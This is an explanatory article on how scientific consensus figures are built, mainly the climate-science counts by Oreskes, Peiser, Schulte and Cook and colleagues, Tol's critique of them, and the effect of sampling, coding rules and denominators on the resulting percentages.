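# Measuring scientific consensus: literature counts, expert surveys and their application to AI risk

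## What a consensus figure measures

A consensus figure is the percentage of papers or scientists that a researcher counts as accepting a stated claim. The best-known example is the statement that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Researchers have published many such figures for climate science, most of them since 2004. They have read paper abstracts, sent out questionnaires, ranked scientists by their publications and tallied signatures. More recently, AI researchers have answered survey questions about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future.

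The "97 percent" figure comes from several studies. In *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues sorted thousands of abstracts and found that 97.1 percent of those taking a position endorsed human-caused warming, whether they attributed some or most of it to humans. When the same team asked authors to classify their own papers, the result was 97.2 percent. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman had already reported about 97 percent in 2009, for actively publishing climatologists who answered a questionnaire on whether human activity contributes significantly to warming. In 2010, William Anderegg and colleagues found that 97 to 98 percent of the most-published researchers on a list they built from public statements agreed that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming. Depending on the study, the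 figure is therefore a share of abstracts, whole papers, survey respondents or names on a list, and the claim being endorsed also varies.

### Five choices behind the number

Anyone who produces a consensus figure must decide which claim to test, where to look, what to treat as a sign of agreement, how to classify each sign, and what total to divide by.

**The proposition** is the exact claim on which the researcher measures agreement. Anyone who accepts that humans cause most of the recent warming also accepts that the planet is warming, but some people accept only the weaker claim. Agreement should therefore fall or stay level as the claim gets stronger. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2007) tested the fairly weak claim that climate change is happening and human activity is at least part of the reason. She distinguished this from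 the "tempo and mode" of future change, meaning its speed and manner, which climate scientists were still debating.

One of her examples shows that whether a paper counts as dissent depends on the proposition being tested. In 2001 the physicist Willie Soon and several colleagues published a review of the weaknesses of climate models, which opponents of the consensus often cited as peer-reviewed dissent. The review counts as dissent from the proposition that models predict the future climate well, but not from the proposition that humans affect the climate, since Soon and colleagues wrote that their review did not disprove a significant human influence.

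**The sampling frame** is the list from which the researcher draws papers or people. For papers, it usually comes from a database search, so it depends on the search phrase. Oreskes chose "global climate change" because "global warming" might look like a loaded term. Cook and colleagues used both phrases and found about 12,000 papers; they noted that "climate change" alone would have returned 43,548. For people, the frame might be a society's membership roll or everyone who has published in a set of journals. In 1997 an American advocacy group, Citizens for a Sound Economy, commissioned a survey of the country's 48 official state climatologists, of whom 36 took part. They held, by 44 percent to 17, that global warming was largely natural. However carefully they answered, the result can't be generalized to the people who publish research on the causes of warming.

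**The signal** is what the researcher takes as a sign of someone's view: a paper, an answer or a signature. Oreskes preferred papers because anyone can say anything, but a published result has had to satisfy expert reviewers. However, a paper contains only what its authors needed to write for that paper, which may have nothing to do with the proposition. An answer to a questionnaire states the person's opinion directly, but respondents face no penalty for being wrong, and those who reply may differ in opinion from those who do not (non-response bias). A signature publicly identifies a supporter, but there is usually no record of how many people saw the statement and declined to sign.

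The choice of signal also determines the unit being counted. A scientist who wrote ten papers contributes ten items to a count of papers but only one to a count of people.

**The coding rule** determines which signals count as agreement. For papers, the main question is how to treat implicit endorsement. A paper endorses a proposition explicitly when it states that the proposition is true, and implicitly when its reasoning assumes it. For example, a study of how to cut carbon emissions might assume that humans are warming the planet without saying so. A no-position paper is one whose coded text neither supports nor rejects the proposition. Implicit endorsement is hard to distinguish from no position because, as Oreskes noted, experts write for other experts and see no need to repeat what everyone in the field already accepts. A strict rule that counts only explicit statements will therefore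 miss agreement where it is most complete, but a loose rule will credit authors with views they never expressed.

The rule for counting a paper as an endorsement can change the result greatly. Oreskes assumed that papers on the impacts of climate change, or on ways to limit it, accept that humans are causing it, and so found that 75 percent of her sample endorsed the consensus. Cook and colleagues applied their stricter rule to almost the same papers and found 28 percent.

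Surveys also need coding rules, because someone has to decide which answers to group together. David Ridenour's *The Myth of Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* (1997), published by the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative American think tank, cited a survey of more than 400 climate researchers in which only 10 percent "strongly agreed" that global warming was certainly under way. It also reported that 35 percent disagreed or were undecided. Roughly 65 percent therefore agreed to some degree, so the same answers could support a headline figure of 10 percent or 65 percent. A month later, the think tank's *Talking Points on the Environment #38* (1998) gave a figure of 81 percent from a Gallup survey of climatologists. This combined those who believed temperatures had not risen, those who thought any rise lay within natural variation, and those who were uncertain whether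 or why warming had occurred. Someone who is unsure of the cause has not rejected a human one, and the total doesn't show how many of the 81 percent were merely unsure.

### The denominator

The remaining choice is what to divide by. Let E be the number of items (papers or people) that endorse the proposition, R the number that reject it, U the number that express uncertainty about it, and N the number that take no position. U and N are easy to confuse. An abstract belongs in U if it contains a statement that the cause of warming is still unknown, and in N if it contains nothing on the matter. Two formulas are in common use:

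Share of all items = E / (E + R + U + N)

Share of position-takers = E / (E + R + U)

Position-takers are the papers or people left after excluding those with no position. Three invented sets of 1,000 papers show how much the results can differ.

| Set | E | R | U | N | Share of all items | Share of position-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 6 | 4 | 800 | 19% | 95% |
| B | 760 | 24 | 16 | 200 | 76% | 95% |
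| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 990 | 1% | 100% |

The share of all items equals the share of position-takers multiplied by the fraction of items that take a position, which for set A is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A low share of all items can come from disagreement or from silence, and a reader can't tell which from that number alone. The share of position-takers excludes silent items, but in set C it is 100 percent on the basis of only ten papers. The abstracts that Cook and colleagues coded look more like set A than set B. Their 97.1 percent is a share of position-takers, and the share of all abstracts was 32.6 percent.

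Both percentages are calculated correctly. But reading the share of endorsements among papers that take a position as the share of scientists who accept the claim assumes that the papers that take no position would divide in the same way. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 papers come from authors who accept a proposition and 100 from authors who reject it. If those who accept it say so in one abstract out of five, there are 180 endorsements. If those who reject it say so in four abstracts out of five, there are 80 rejections, and the share of endorsements is 180/260, or 69 percent. If they say so in only one abstract out of twenty, there are 5 rejections and the share is 180/185, or 97 percent. Real agreement is 90 percent in both cases. Interpreting the share therefore requires some idea of whether dissenters are more or less likely than others to put their view in writing, which the count itself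 does not provide.

In a survey, N covers respondents who skip the question or choose "no opinion". People who never return the questionnaire appear in neither formula.

### Agreement, evidence and official assessment

A consensus figure describes scientists or their papers, not the evidence on what is warming the planet. Much of that evidence comes from climate attribution, which estimates how much of an observed change each possible cause accounts for. Researchers commonly compare the measured warming with model runs that include human emissions and with runs that leave them out. Two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its job is to assess this and other published research for governments, not to produce new research.

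An IPCC conclusion is therefore a third kind of thing, a judgment about the evidence that appointed authors draft and revise in response to reviewers. It often includes a probability. In 2001 the panel judged it "likely" that rising greenhouse gas concentrations had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely", its term for a probability above 90 percent. This probability is how likely the claim is on the evidence, whereas the 97 percent consensus figure is the share of papers or people that accept it. The two are easily confused, but even if every scientist in a field agreed that a claim had a 60 percent chance of being true, the claim would still be open. By 2023 the IPCC was stating the basic claim without a probability, and *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) quotes its conclusion that human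 activities have "unequivocally caused global warming".

Literature counts can serve as a check on official assessments. Ridenour objected that the scientists who contributed to the IPCC's 1995 report did not necessarily support its conclusions. He quoted a participant, John Zillman, who said that each chapter's lead authors had the final say on reviewers' comments, and that this had led to suggestions that some of them ignored valid criticism. Oreskes thought it unlikely that the IPCC and the scientific societies had strayed far from their members' opinions, given how many people comment on such documents, but she conceded that they might play down dissent. She presented her count of abstracts as a test of this. If official bodies had been hiding sizeable opposition, it should have appeared in the journals.

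Ridenour also argued in his article that satellite data showed slight cooling over the previous 18 years and had therefore refuted global warming, whatever scientists thought. This claim is about temperatures, so testing it requires examining the satellite record rather than counting papers or scientists. Whether agreement among experts gives an outsider good reason to believe them is a separate question.

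### Why researchers began counting

Scientists do not normally poll one another. As Oreskes described it, they learn what their colleagues think from journals, conferences and hallway conversations. The demand for a consensus figure came from a public argument about whether climate scientists agreed.

Part of that argument was organised. Cook and colleagues report that in 1991 the Western Fuels Association, an American coal-supply cooperative, spent $510,000 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", using dissenting scientists as spokesmen. In his article of December 1997, the month of the Kyoto climate negotiations, Ridenour asked how newspapers could know that a consensus existed: "Did they poll climate scientists?" The question was fair, given the evidence then available. One piece of that evidence was a letter with 2,611 signatories, and Citizens for a Sound Economy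 estimated that only about 10 percent of them had experience in fields connected with climate science.

The Republican pollster Frank Luntz set out the political reasoning in a memo. "Voters believe there's no consensus about global warming within the scientific community," he wrote, and he warned that their views would change if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore advised his clients to keep stressing the lack of certainty. In *Frank Luntz*, an interview recorded in 2006 for the American public television series Frontline, he confirmed that the words were his. He said that he had done most of the work in 1997 and 1998, when in his view the science was still uncertain, and that he would no longer include the passage.

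Like Luntz, Cook and colleagues held that public support for climate policy depends on how far people think scientists agree, but they drew the opposite lesson. They meant their count to help close the "consensus gap", their term for the difference between perceived and actual agreement. This aim explains why a single memorable percentage has been so prominent in the debate. It does not make the count wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the choices behind it.

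Polls confirm that many Americans did not think scientists agreed, though how many depends on the question. Gallup (2021) has asked since 1997 whether most scientists believe that global warming is occurring, believe that it is not, or are unsure. The share answering that most scientists believe it is occurring was 48 percent in 1997, 65 percent in both 2006 and 2008, and 52 percent in 2010, a drop that Gallup (2010) tentatively linked to news reports about alleged doctoring of the temperature record. In 2021 it was 68 percent overall, 87 percent among Democrats and 44 percent among Republicans. Cook and colleagues, however, cite polls from 1997 to 2007 in which around 60 percent of the public saw significant disagreement among scientists about whether warming was happening. The two findings are compatible, since a person can believe both that most scientists accept warming and that many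 dispute it.

The gap remained in April 2026, when a survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 54 percent of Americans said most scientists think global warming is happening, 25 percent saw a lot of disagreement, and 19 percent did not know enough to say. The 54 percent cannot be read as a fall from Gallup's 68 percent, because the two surveys offered different answer choices. Both asked only about whether warming is happening, a weaker claim than those behind the 97 percent figures. On the separate question of what people themselves believe about the cause, *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (Branch 2026) reports that 48 percent of Americans said in March 2026 that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity.

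## The 2004 count of 928 climate abstracts

In December 2004, *Science* published a one-page essay by Naomi Oreskes. Most of the counts described below either copy its method or are critiques of it. The IPCC, the US National Academy of Sciences and the main American societies for meteorology and geophysics had all concluded that humans were changing the climate. Oreskes searched the journals for researchers who disagreed, to test whether these official statements hid dissent.

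Oreskes searched the Web of Science, an Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) database that indexes papers from thousands of refereed journals. Her search covered 1993 to 2003, starting with the first year for which the database consistently carried abstracts. She deleted papers that had the search phrase among their keywords but were about something else, which left 928 abstracts. She sorted these into six categories: explicit endorsement of the consensus position, evaluation of impacts, mitigation proposals (ways of limiting climate change), methods, palaeoclimate (the climate of the distant past), and rejection of the consensus position.

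Oreskes counted the 75 percent of papers in the first three categories as accepting the consensus, explicitly or implicitly. She counted the other 25 percent, which dealt with methods or palaeoclimate, as taking no position. She placed no papers in the rejection category.

Oreskes defined the consensus as the IPCC's 2001 statement that most of the recent warming was likely due to greenhouse gases. Her 2007 chapter required only that human activity be part of the reason for the warming, but she used "most" when answering critics, in a Los Angeles Times article quoted in *Naomi Oreskes Answers* (2006) and in a reply published by DeSmog (2007), a website that tracks climate misinformation. Readers were unsure from the start how much of the warming the consensus attributed to humans. Eric Steig's *Statistical analysis of consensus* (2004), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, first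 described the consensus as warming "due in part" to humans. Steig then changed this to "a significant fraction" because Oreskes's own statement was stronger.

The wording affects her two results in opposite ways. Finding no papers that reject the claim is more impressive if the claim is that humans caused "most" of the warming, because a paper that attributed 60 percent of the warming to the sun would contradict "most" but not "part". Endorsement is easier to presume if the claim is that humans caused "part" of it. A biologist studying how warming shifts a bird's breeding season probably accepts that humans contributed to the warming, but may have no view on whether they caused more than half.

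### How much zero out of 928 can show

A sample can contain no rejections even if some papers do reject the consensus. If a fraction p of all papers reject it, the chance that a random sample of 928 contains none of them is (1 − p)^928. This chance is about 40 percent if p is 0.1 percent, and about 6 percent if p is 0.3 percent. Steig concluded, with roughly 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.3 percent of papers went against the consensus.

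That calculation treats the abstracts as a random sample of the climate literature, but they were the papers that matched one search phrase. Oreskes estimated that the whole literature probably contained more than ten thousand papers and had no doubt that some of the other papers' authors had expressed sceptical views. It is unclear whether the phrase favours one side. Readers of the website Skeptical Science have argued both that doubters would avoid the term "climate change" and that they use it more than anyone.

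The finding of zero dissenting abstracts also covers only work that journals accepted. In the Los Angeles Times, Oreskes wrote that journals will "of course" reject papers that rehash questions already answered, and that this explained her findings. She took this to mean that the dissenters had nothing new to offer. A critic could take the same remark as an admission that peer review had filtered out the dissent. The count includes no rejected manuscripts, so it can't be used to tell which interpretation is right.

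### The missing word

Nobody could have repeated the count from the essay as first printed, because it gave the wrong search phrase, "climate change". Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) changed this to "global climate change" in January 2005.

The extra word cuts the sample to about a tenth. Benny Peiser, a social anthropologist at Liverpool John Moores University, tried both phrases for 1993 to 2003. The shorter one returned almost 12,000 papers and the longer one 1,247 documents, according to a draft letter quoted in *"Science", "con-sensus" and censorship* (2005), a post on the blog Climate Audit. Someone who used the printed phrase would have read about 11,000 papers that Oreskes never looked at, and any that rejected the consensus would have seemed to refute her.

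Even with the right phrase, Peiser's search returned 1,247 documents, well above Oreskes's 928. About a tenth of his had no abstract, which left 1,117, and Oreskes had removed an unstated number of hers as off the subject. Peiser asked "Why 928 and not 929?" in an email of May 2005, reproduced by Schmidt (2005) in *Peiser cuts off communication over his honesty*. The question was reasonable, because Oreskes's essay had no list of the papers, no written coding rules and no figure for how often two readers agreed on a category.

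### Impact studies as implicit acceptance

The essay also gave only the combined figure of 75 percent. Oreskes broke it down in her later chapter: about 20 percent of the papers explicitly endorsed the consensus, about half dealt with impacts, and 5 percent proposed mitigation. So about two-thirds of the papers she counted as accepting the consensus were impact studies whose abstracts did not explicitly endorse it.

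Oreskes's assumption is safer for papers on mitigation than for papers on impacts. A plan to slow climate change by cutting emissions makes little sense unless emissions are causing it, but a study of how higher temperatures affect a forest makes sense whatever the cause. She acknowledged in the essay that authors working on impacts, methods or past climates "might believe that current climate change is natural", but noted that none of the papers argued this.

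This answer supports the finding that no abstracts rejected the consensus, but gives much less support to the finding that 75 percent accepted it. If nobody argued for a natural cause, the rejection category should be empty. It doesn't follow that half the sample should count as acceptance when the methods papers, which didn't state a position on the cause either, do not. James Lawrence Powell's later count (2012) treated papers on methods and palaeoclimate as implicit acceptance too. Oreskes's figure would have been 100 percent under his rule.

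### Peiser's 34 abstracts

Peiser sent his recount to Science, which did not publish it. The text circulated as *The Letter Science Magazine Refused to Print* (2005). He used Oreskes's six categories and added two, one for natural factors in climate change and one for abstracts unrelated to recent climate change. He concluded that his results "essentially falsify her study". The table compares his counts, some of which come from the blog post *naomi oreskes her study errata* (2005), with the approximate shares in Oreskes's chapter.

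| Category | Oreskes (928 abstracts) | Peiser (1,117 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement | about 20% | 13 (1%) |
| Impacts | about 50% | 322 (29%) |
| Mitigation | about 5% | 89 (8%) |
| Methods | about 15% | 67 (6%) |
| Palaeoclimate | just under 10% | 87 (8%) |
| Rejection (for Peiser, rejection or doubt) | 0 | 34 (3%) |
| Natural factors | no such category | 44 (4%) |
| Unrelated to recent climate change | no such category | 470 (42%) |

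Peiser's counts add up to 1,126, nine more than the number of abstracts he read, so either he put a few abstracts in two categories or one of the totals is wrong.

Under Oreskes's rule, his first three rows count as acceptance and total 38 percent, about half her figure. Part of the gap may come from the search, since he included every type of document and used the social science and humanities indexes as well as the science one. But the two readers also differ by a factor of more than fifteen on explicit endorsement. That should be the easiest category to recognise, but without a written rule, each reader has to judge what counts as explicit.

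The 34 supposed rejections attracted the most attention. Peiser had widened the category from papers that reject the consensus to papers that "reject or question" it, which merges R with U in the earlier notation. Oreskes had no category for U. One of Peiser's examples is a 1993 article by Fernau and colleagues, who wrote that greenhouse warming could not yet be distinguished from natural variability in the historical record. The article expressed uncertainty, and it did so eight years before the IPCC sentence Peiser was judging it against. Other items were irrelevant, such as a comparison of methods for estimating the mass of tree roots.

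According to Skeptical Science's *What does Naomi Oreskes' study on consensus show?*, most of the 34 abstracts don't reject the consensus and the rest are editorials or letters. John Cook, who wrote that page, also led the 2013 count, so he was not neutral, but anyone could check his claims because Peiser had released the list. The environmental magazine Grist pointed out that 34 abstracts would be only 3 percent of the total even if all of them did reject the consensus.

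Peiser moderated his claim in stages. In February 2005 he thought it "highly improbable" that all 34 abstracts were ambiguous. In May he told Brian Schmidt, a blogger who had accused him of dishonesty, that "a few abstracts" rejected the consensus. He also said he didn't know whether his search had been wider than Oreskes's, although he had publicly claimed to have analysed the same set. In late 2006 he wrote to the Australian television programme Media Watch that he had publicly withdrawn this part of his critique, and that he did not doubt that "the overwhelming majority of climatologists" attributed the current warming mostly to humans.

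Skeptical Science goes too far in presenting this as a retraction of his criticism. As readers pointed out below the article, Peiser went on to write that the majority was "far from unanimous". He still maintained that only 13 abstracts explicitly endorsed the consensus and that Oreskes had overlooked a few rejections. The first complaint has some force against her 75 percent figure for endorsement. The second concerns her count of zero rejections, but Peiser, a hostile reader who went looking for dissent, had reduced his own count from 34 abstracts to a few.

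### Pielke on the spread of opinion

The political scientist Roger Pielke (2005) did not dispute the count. His May 2005 letter in Science, *Consensus about climate change?*, described a consensus as "a measure of a central tendency" with a distribution of views around it, almost all of them within legitimate scientific debate. He wanted climate policies that would work across that whole distribution, so that the exact position of the middle would matter less. Oreskes replied that she agreed that disputes over scientific uncertainty distracted from the question of what to do, and that she had only meant to show that people had exaggerated the disagreement.

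Pielke (2006), in *On the Value of "Consensus"*, used the IPCC's own sentence as an example, in which "likely" meant a probability of between roughly two-thirds and 90 percent. Pielke, who accepted the IPCC consensus himself, asked whether a scientist who put the probability at 60 percent was a sceptic, and one who put it at 95 percent an alarmist. He had no answer, and in his experience five IPCC contributors would give five different ones. Oreskes's categories cannot capture such differences, because they sort papers by subject and by whether the authors endorse or reject one sentence.

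Twenty years later, in *Your Questions, My Answers*, Pielke recalled Oreskes as claiming universal agreement with no dissent. She had reported only that she found no dissenting papers in a sample. His broader point, that scientists agree more closely on some findings than on others, still holds. He wrote that their views are close together on the warming of the past century but not on tropical cyclone activity in 2100.

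### Schulte's later sample

Klaus-Martin Schulte, a surgeon at King's College Hospital in London, was worried that alarm about the climate was distressing his patients. In *Scientific Consensus on Climate Change?* (2008), he ran Oreskes's search on papers from January 2004 to mid-February 2007 and found 539. He counted 244 abstracts (45 percent) as endorsing the consensus, 38 of them explicitly, and 31 (6 percent) as rejecting it, six of them explicitly. He interpreted the change from Oreskes's figures as evidence that scientific opinion had moved significantly away from the consensus.

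That inference requires both readers to have applied the same rule, and Schulte published no rule. For the same period, 1993 to 2003, Oreskes's figure was 75 percent and Peiser's, using her categories, was 38 percent. Changing the reader therefore moved the result by more than the 30 points that Schulte attributed to a change of opinion. Endorsements can also become less common without any growth in dissent. In Common Dreams' *97% Global Warming Consensus Meets Resistance from Scientific Denialism* (2013), one of Cook's co-authors pointed out that, as Oreskes had predicted, fewer recent abstracts took a position on the cause of warming because scientists turn to questions that are still open.

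A rise in rejections would be harder to dismiss, but the six papers Schulte named as outright rejections are a mixed group. One is a 2005 study of how Americans perceive climate risk, by Leiserowitz, whose 2026 poll appears in the previous section. In another, Cao and colleagues discuss how poorly scientists can measure the carbon that land ecosystems absorb. In notes on Schulte's paper, the computer scientist John Mashey accepted only two of the six as rejections and thought both were poor work.

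One of those two papers, by the physicist Nir Shaviv, shows that whether a paper counts as a rejection depends on the proposition. Shaviv estimated that changes in the sun and in cosmic rays should have contributed about 0.47°C of warming over the previous century, if his proposed mechanism was real, and attributed the rest mainly to humans. He therefore rejects the claim that humans caused most of the warming but accepts that they caused some of it. His paper would count as an endorsement under the wording of Oreskes's 2007 chapter.

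The journal's editor, Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, also criticized the survey. In 2007, before the paper appeared, she called it "a bit patchy and nothing new", as quoted in Skeptical Science's *Attempts to cast doubt on scientific consensus on climate change*. Oreskes replied to an early draft that Schulte had misrepresented her question, which was how many papers disagreed with the IPCC sentence. Her reply defended her count of zero such papers, which is easier to defend than her other figure.

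### The same years under a stricter rule

In 2013, as part of a larger study, Cook and colleagues repeated the search with Oreskes's phrase and years. They discarded 38 papers that had no abstract, were not peer reviewed or were not about climate, which left 894. Their search had therefore returned 932 papers, four more than Oreskes's 928. This is much closer than Peiser's count, and it suggests that the corrected phrase recovers roughly Oreskes's sample.

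None of the 894 abstracts rejected the consensus, but only 28 percent endorsed it and 72 percent took no position. Cook and colleagues counted an abstract as an endorsement if it stated or implied a human cause, and did not count a paper's subject alone.

Between the two counts, 47 percent of the sample, or about 420 abstracts, moved from acceptance to no position, and none moved to rejection. Impact studies probably account for most of these, since Oreskes's explicit endorsements and mitigation papers together made up about 25 percent, close to the stricter total. Cook and colleagues also tested a weaker claim, counting abstracts that attributed some of the warming to humans as well as those that attributed most of it. That should have raised their figure, so the effect of the coding rule may be even larger than 47 points.

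Under both rules, 100 percent of the papers that took a position accepted the consensus. The 75 percent largely reflects how many authors wrote about impacts, so it can't be read as the share known to accept the consensus. The 28 percent also doesn't mean that the other 72 percent had doubts.

Authors' ratings of their own papers offer some evidence of what was left out of the abstracts that stated no position. Authors classified 71 of the 894 papers, and rated 69 percent of those as endorsing human-caused warming. They were rating the whole paper, which has more room than an abstract to mention a cause. If the 71 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, giving a range of 58 to 80 percent that includes Oreskes's figure and excludes the stricter one. But they were the 8 percent whose authors chose to reply. The totals could also be similar even if Oreskes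 and the authors classified individual papers differently. She may have counted some impact studies whose authors took no position and missed some methods papers whose authors endorsed the consensus, with the errors cancelling out. Checking this would require comparing her category for each of the 71 papers with its author's answer.

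## Rating nearly 12,000 climate abstracts for endorsement

John Cook and colleagues used a sample about thirteen times as large as Oreskes's and published the list of papers, coding rules and agreement figures that her essay had lacked. Cook recruited 24 volunteers through Skeptical Science, the website he ran, and the journal Environmental Research Letters published the results in May 2013.

In March 2012 the team searched the Web of Science for articles from 1991 to 2011 on the topics "global warming" or "global climate change", and they updated the search in May. The search returned 12,465 papers. The team removed 186 that were not peer reviewed, 288 that were not about climate and 47 that had no abstract, which left 11,944 papers by 29,083 authors. They classed research on people's opinions as "not about climate", so they would have excluded the study of American risk perception that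 Schulte counted as a rejection.

### The seven levels

Raters used written definitions to give each abstract a level from 1 to 7. The economist Richard Tol tabulated how many abstracts ended up at each level in his critique of the study, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). The table combines his counts with the team's definitions and paraphrases of their examples.

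| Level | What the abstract does | Example | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explicit endorsement, with amount | States that humans are the main cause of recent warming | Greenhouse gases mainly caused the warming of the 20th century | 64 |
| 2. Explicit endorsement, no amount | States that humans are causing warming, or treats this as known | Emissions of various greenhouse gases contribute to climate change | 922 |
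| 3. Implicit endorsement | Reasons as if humans were causing warming | Storing carbon in soil is important for limiting climate change | 2,910 |
| 4a. No position | Does not mention the cause | None given | 7,930 |
| 4b. Uncertain | States that the human role is undetermined | The extent of human-induced warming is inconclusive | 40 (estimated) |
| 5. Implicit rejection | Implies that humans have had little effect | Natural causes could explain most or all of the century's warming | 54 |
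| 6. Explicit rejection, no amount | Rejects or minimizes the human role | Temperature records hardly support a "catastrophic view" of the greenhouse effect | 15 |
| 7. Explicit rejection, with amount | States that humans cause less than half of the warming | The human contribution is negligible | 9 |

Level 1 abstracts endorse the claim that humans cause most of the warming, while levels 2 and 3 require only that humans cause some of it. Three-quarters of the endorsements are implicit, and only 64 are at level 1. Critics accepted just 41 of those 64 and divided by all 11,944 abstracts to get a consensus of 0.3 percent.

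The rejection levels are also loosely defined. The example for level 6 is an abstract that finds little support for a catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect. A researcher could agree with that finding and still think that humans were causing most of the warming.

### Two readers for each abstract

A web page showed raters the title and text of randomly selected abstracts. It hid the authors, institutions, journal and date so that nobody would code a paper as a rejection because a well-known sceptic had written it. At least two people rated each abstract. Twelve of the volunteers did 97 percent of the rating, averaging about 1,900 abstracts each.

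The first two raters chose different levels for 33 percent of the abstracts. They could then compare their reasons, still anonymous to each other, and change their ratings, which reduced the disagreement to 16 percent. A third person decided the roughly 1,900 remaining cases.

Much of the initial 67 percent agreement could be expected by chance, because most abstracts take no position. Two people who assigned levels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 51 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. The paper does not report kappa, but these figures imply a value of roughly 0.3, which is low. However, many of the disagreements, such as those between levels 2 and 3, do not affect the final percentage.

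### From 7,970 silent abstracts to 40 uncertain ones

At first the raters used a single level 4 for both silent papers (N in the earlier notation) and uncertain ones (U), and it contained 7,970 abstracts. After finishing the ratings, the team reread a random sample of 1,000 of these to separate the two groups. Tol reports that they found five uncertain abstracts, or 0.5 percent. At that rate, there would be about 40 among the 7,970.

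The figure of 40 uncertain papers is an extrapolation from five identified papers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 93. Endorsements would make up 97.7 percent of the abstracts that took a position if there were 13 uncertain papers, and 95.8 percent if there were 93, so the small sample adds about one percentage point of uncertainty in either direction.

Tol also objected that the team had published no protocol, so outsiders could not tell whether they had planned this step. He thought that adding it afterwards would invalidate the result. An earlier conference poster by Cook and colleagues partly supports his suspicion, since it lists 3,896 endorsements, 78 rejections and 7,970 abstracts with no position, but no uncertain group. By those counts, 98.0 percent of the abstracts that took a position endorsed the consensus, so if the team did add the step late, it lowered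 their headline figure by about a point.

With the 40 abstracts moved out of the no-position group, the two formulas give:

Share of all items = 3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40 + 7,930) = 3,896 / 11,944 = 32.6%

Share of position-takers = 3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1%

Counting authors instead of papers raises the second figure to 98.4 percent, because endorsing abstracts had 3.4 authors on average, compared with 2.0 for rejecting ones.

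### What authors said about their own papers

The raters all accepted that humans were causing global warming, and Cook and colleagues acknowledged that this might have led the raters to see endorsement where there was none. As a check, they emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, using the whole paper and not just the abstract. The 1,200 replies (14 percent) yielded usable self-ratings for 2,142 papers.

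| Position | Abstract, rated by volunteers | Whole paper, rated by authors |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 791 | 1,342 |
| No position or undecided | 1,339 | 761 |
| Rejects | 12 | 39 |
| Endorsements as share of endorsements and rejections | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The 97.2 percent is close to the 97.1 percent from the abstracts, but the two figures are calculated differently. The abstract figure is drawn from all 11,944 papers and includes the 40 uncertain ones in its denominator. When both sets of ratings cover the same 2,142 papers and have no uncertain group, endorsement is 98.5 percent by the volunteers' ratings and 97.2 percent by the authors' own. The authors reported about three times as many rejections as the volunteers had found.

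Authors also reported far more endorsements than the volunteers did, mostly in papers whose abstracts took no position. They rated 54 percent of those papers as endorsing human-caused warming. On average, their ratings were 0.6 levels closer to endorsement than the volunteers', so the volunteers do not seem to have exaggerated endorsement overall.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how many papers with no-position abstracts rejected human-caused warming. Of the 39 papers that their authors rated as rejections, volunteers had coded about 11 abstracts as endorsing and no more than 12 as rejecting. The other 16 to 28 had no-position abstracts, compared with about 720 papers with such abstracts that authors rated as endorsements. So among the papers in this sample that took a position in the full text but not in the abstract, 96 to 98 percent endorsed human-caused warming.

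The volunteers did sometimes read too much into an abstract. Subtracting those 720 endorsements from the authors' total leaves at most 622 from the 791 abstracts coded as endorsing. Allowing for the 11 rejections, authors must have rated about a fifth of those 791 papers as taking no position. This gives some support to Tol's complaint that an implicit endorsement "may be in the mind of the reader only".

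The response rate was 14 percent, so non-response bias could matter a great deal. The team received self-ratings for 20 percent of the papers whose abstracts they had coded as endorsing, 17 percent of those with no position and 15 percent of those coded as rejecting. Scientists who wrote rejecting papers may have been slightly less likely to reply, but only 12 of those papers were self-rated, so the difference could easily be chance. Tol adjusted the self-ratings for the unrepresentative sample and put rejection at 4 percent. The team projected the self-ratings onto all the papers and put endorsement at 96.7 percent. These estimates of the consensus differ by less than a percentage point.

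Self-ratings can reveal views that an author deliberately left unclear in the abstract, which no rule for coding abstracts can detect. Nir Shaviv, whose paper on cosmic rays Schulte had counted as a rejection, complained that the volunteers had wrongly placed his work in the 97 percent. According to Skeptical Science's *The Cook et al. (2013) 97% consensus result is robust*, he accepted that they had coded his abstracts correctly, but said that peer review had kept him from stating his conclusions more openly.

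### Tol's objections to the sample and the raters

Tol, who works at the University of Sussex, had papers in the sample and disagreed with how the volunteers had rated them. Environmental Research Letters rejected his critique, and the journal Energy Policy published it in 2014. "I have very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct," he wrote, but he thought Cook's team had failed to demonstrate it.

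Tol first criticized the search. When he repeated it in May 2013, he found 13,458 papers, and when he dropped the word "global" from "global climate change", he found 53,359. The narrower search had left out three-quarters of the literature, and the remaining quarter was not a random sample. For example, it contained 34 percent of the 50 most-cited papers but only 20 percent of the papers by the most prolific authors. Tol concluded that the sample was unrepresentative, but he did not know in which direction it was biased.

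Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) replied in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)* that many papers on "climate change" are about a single region, and that Tol had offered no evidence that another search would change the percentage. Tol's objection is still a good reason not to describe the result as 97 percent of "the literature", but it doesn't show that the figure is too high, and he did not claim that it did.

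He also argued that the raters were not independent, because they had discussed abstracts on a private forum. The team replied that the discussions were part of their training, concerned a few examples, and had become public only because someone hacked the forum. Even if that is true, the volunteers came from one website and shared an opinion on the question. Agreement between two of them shows that they applied the rule in the same way, but they could share a bias. The self-ratings are a better test for such bias.

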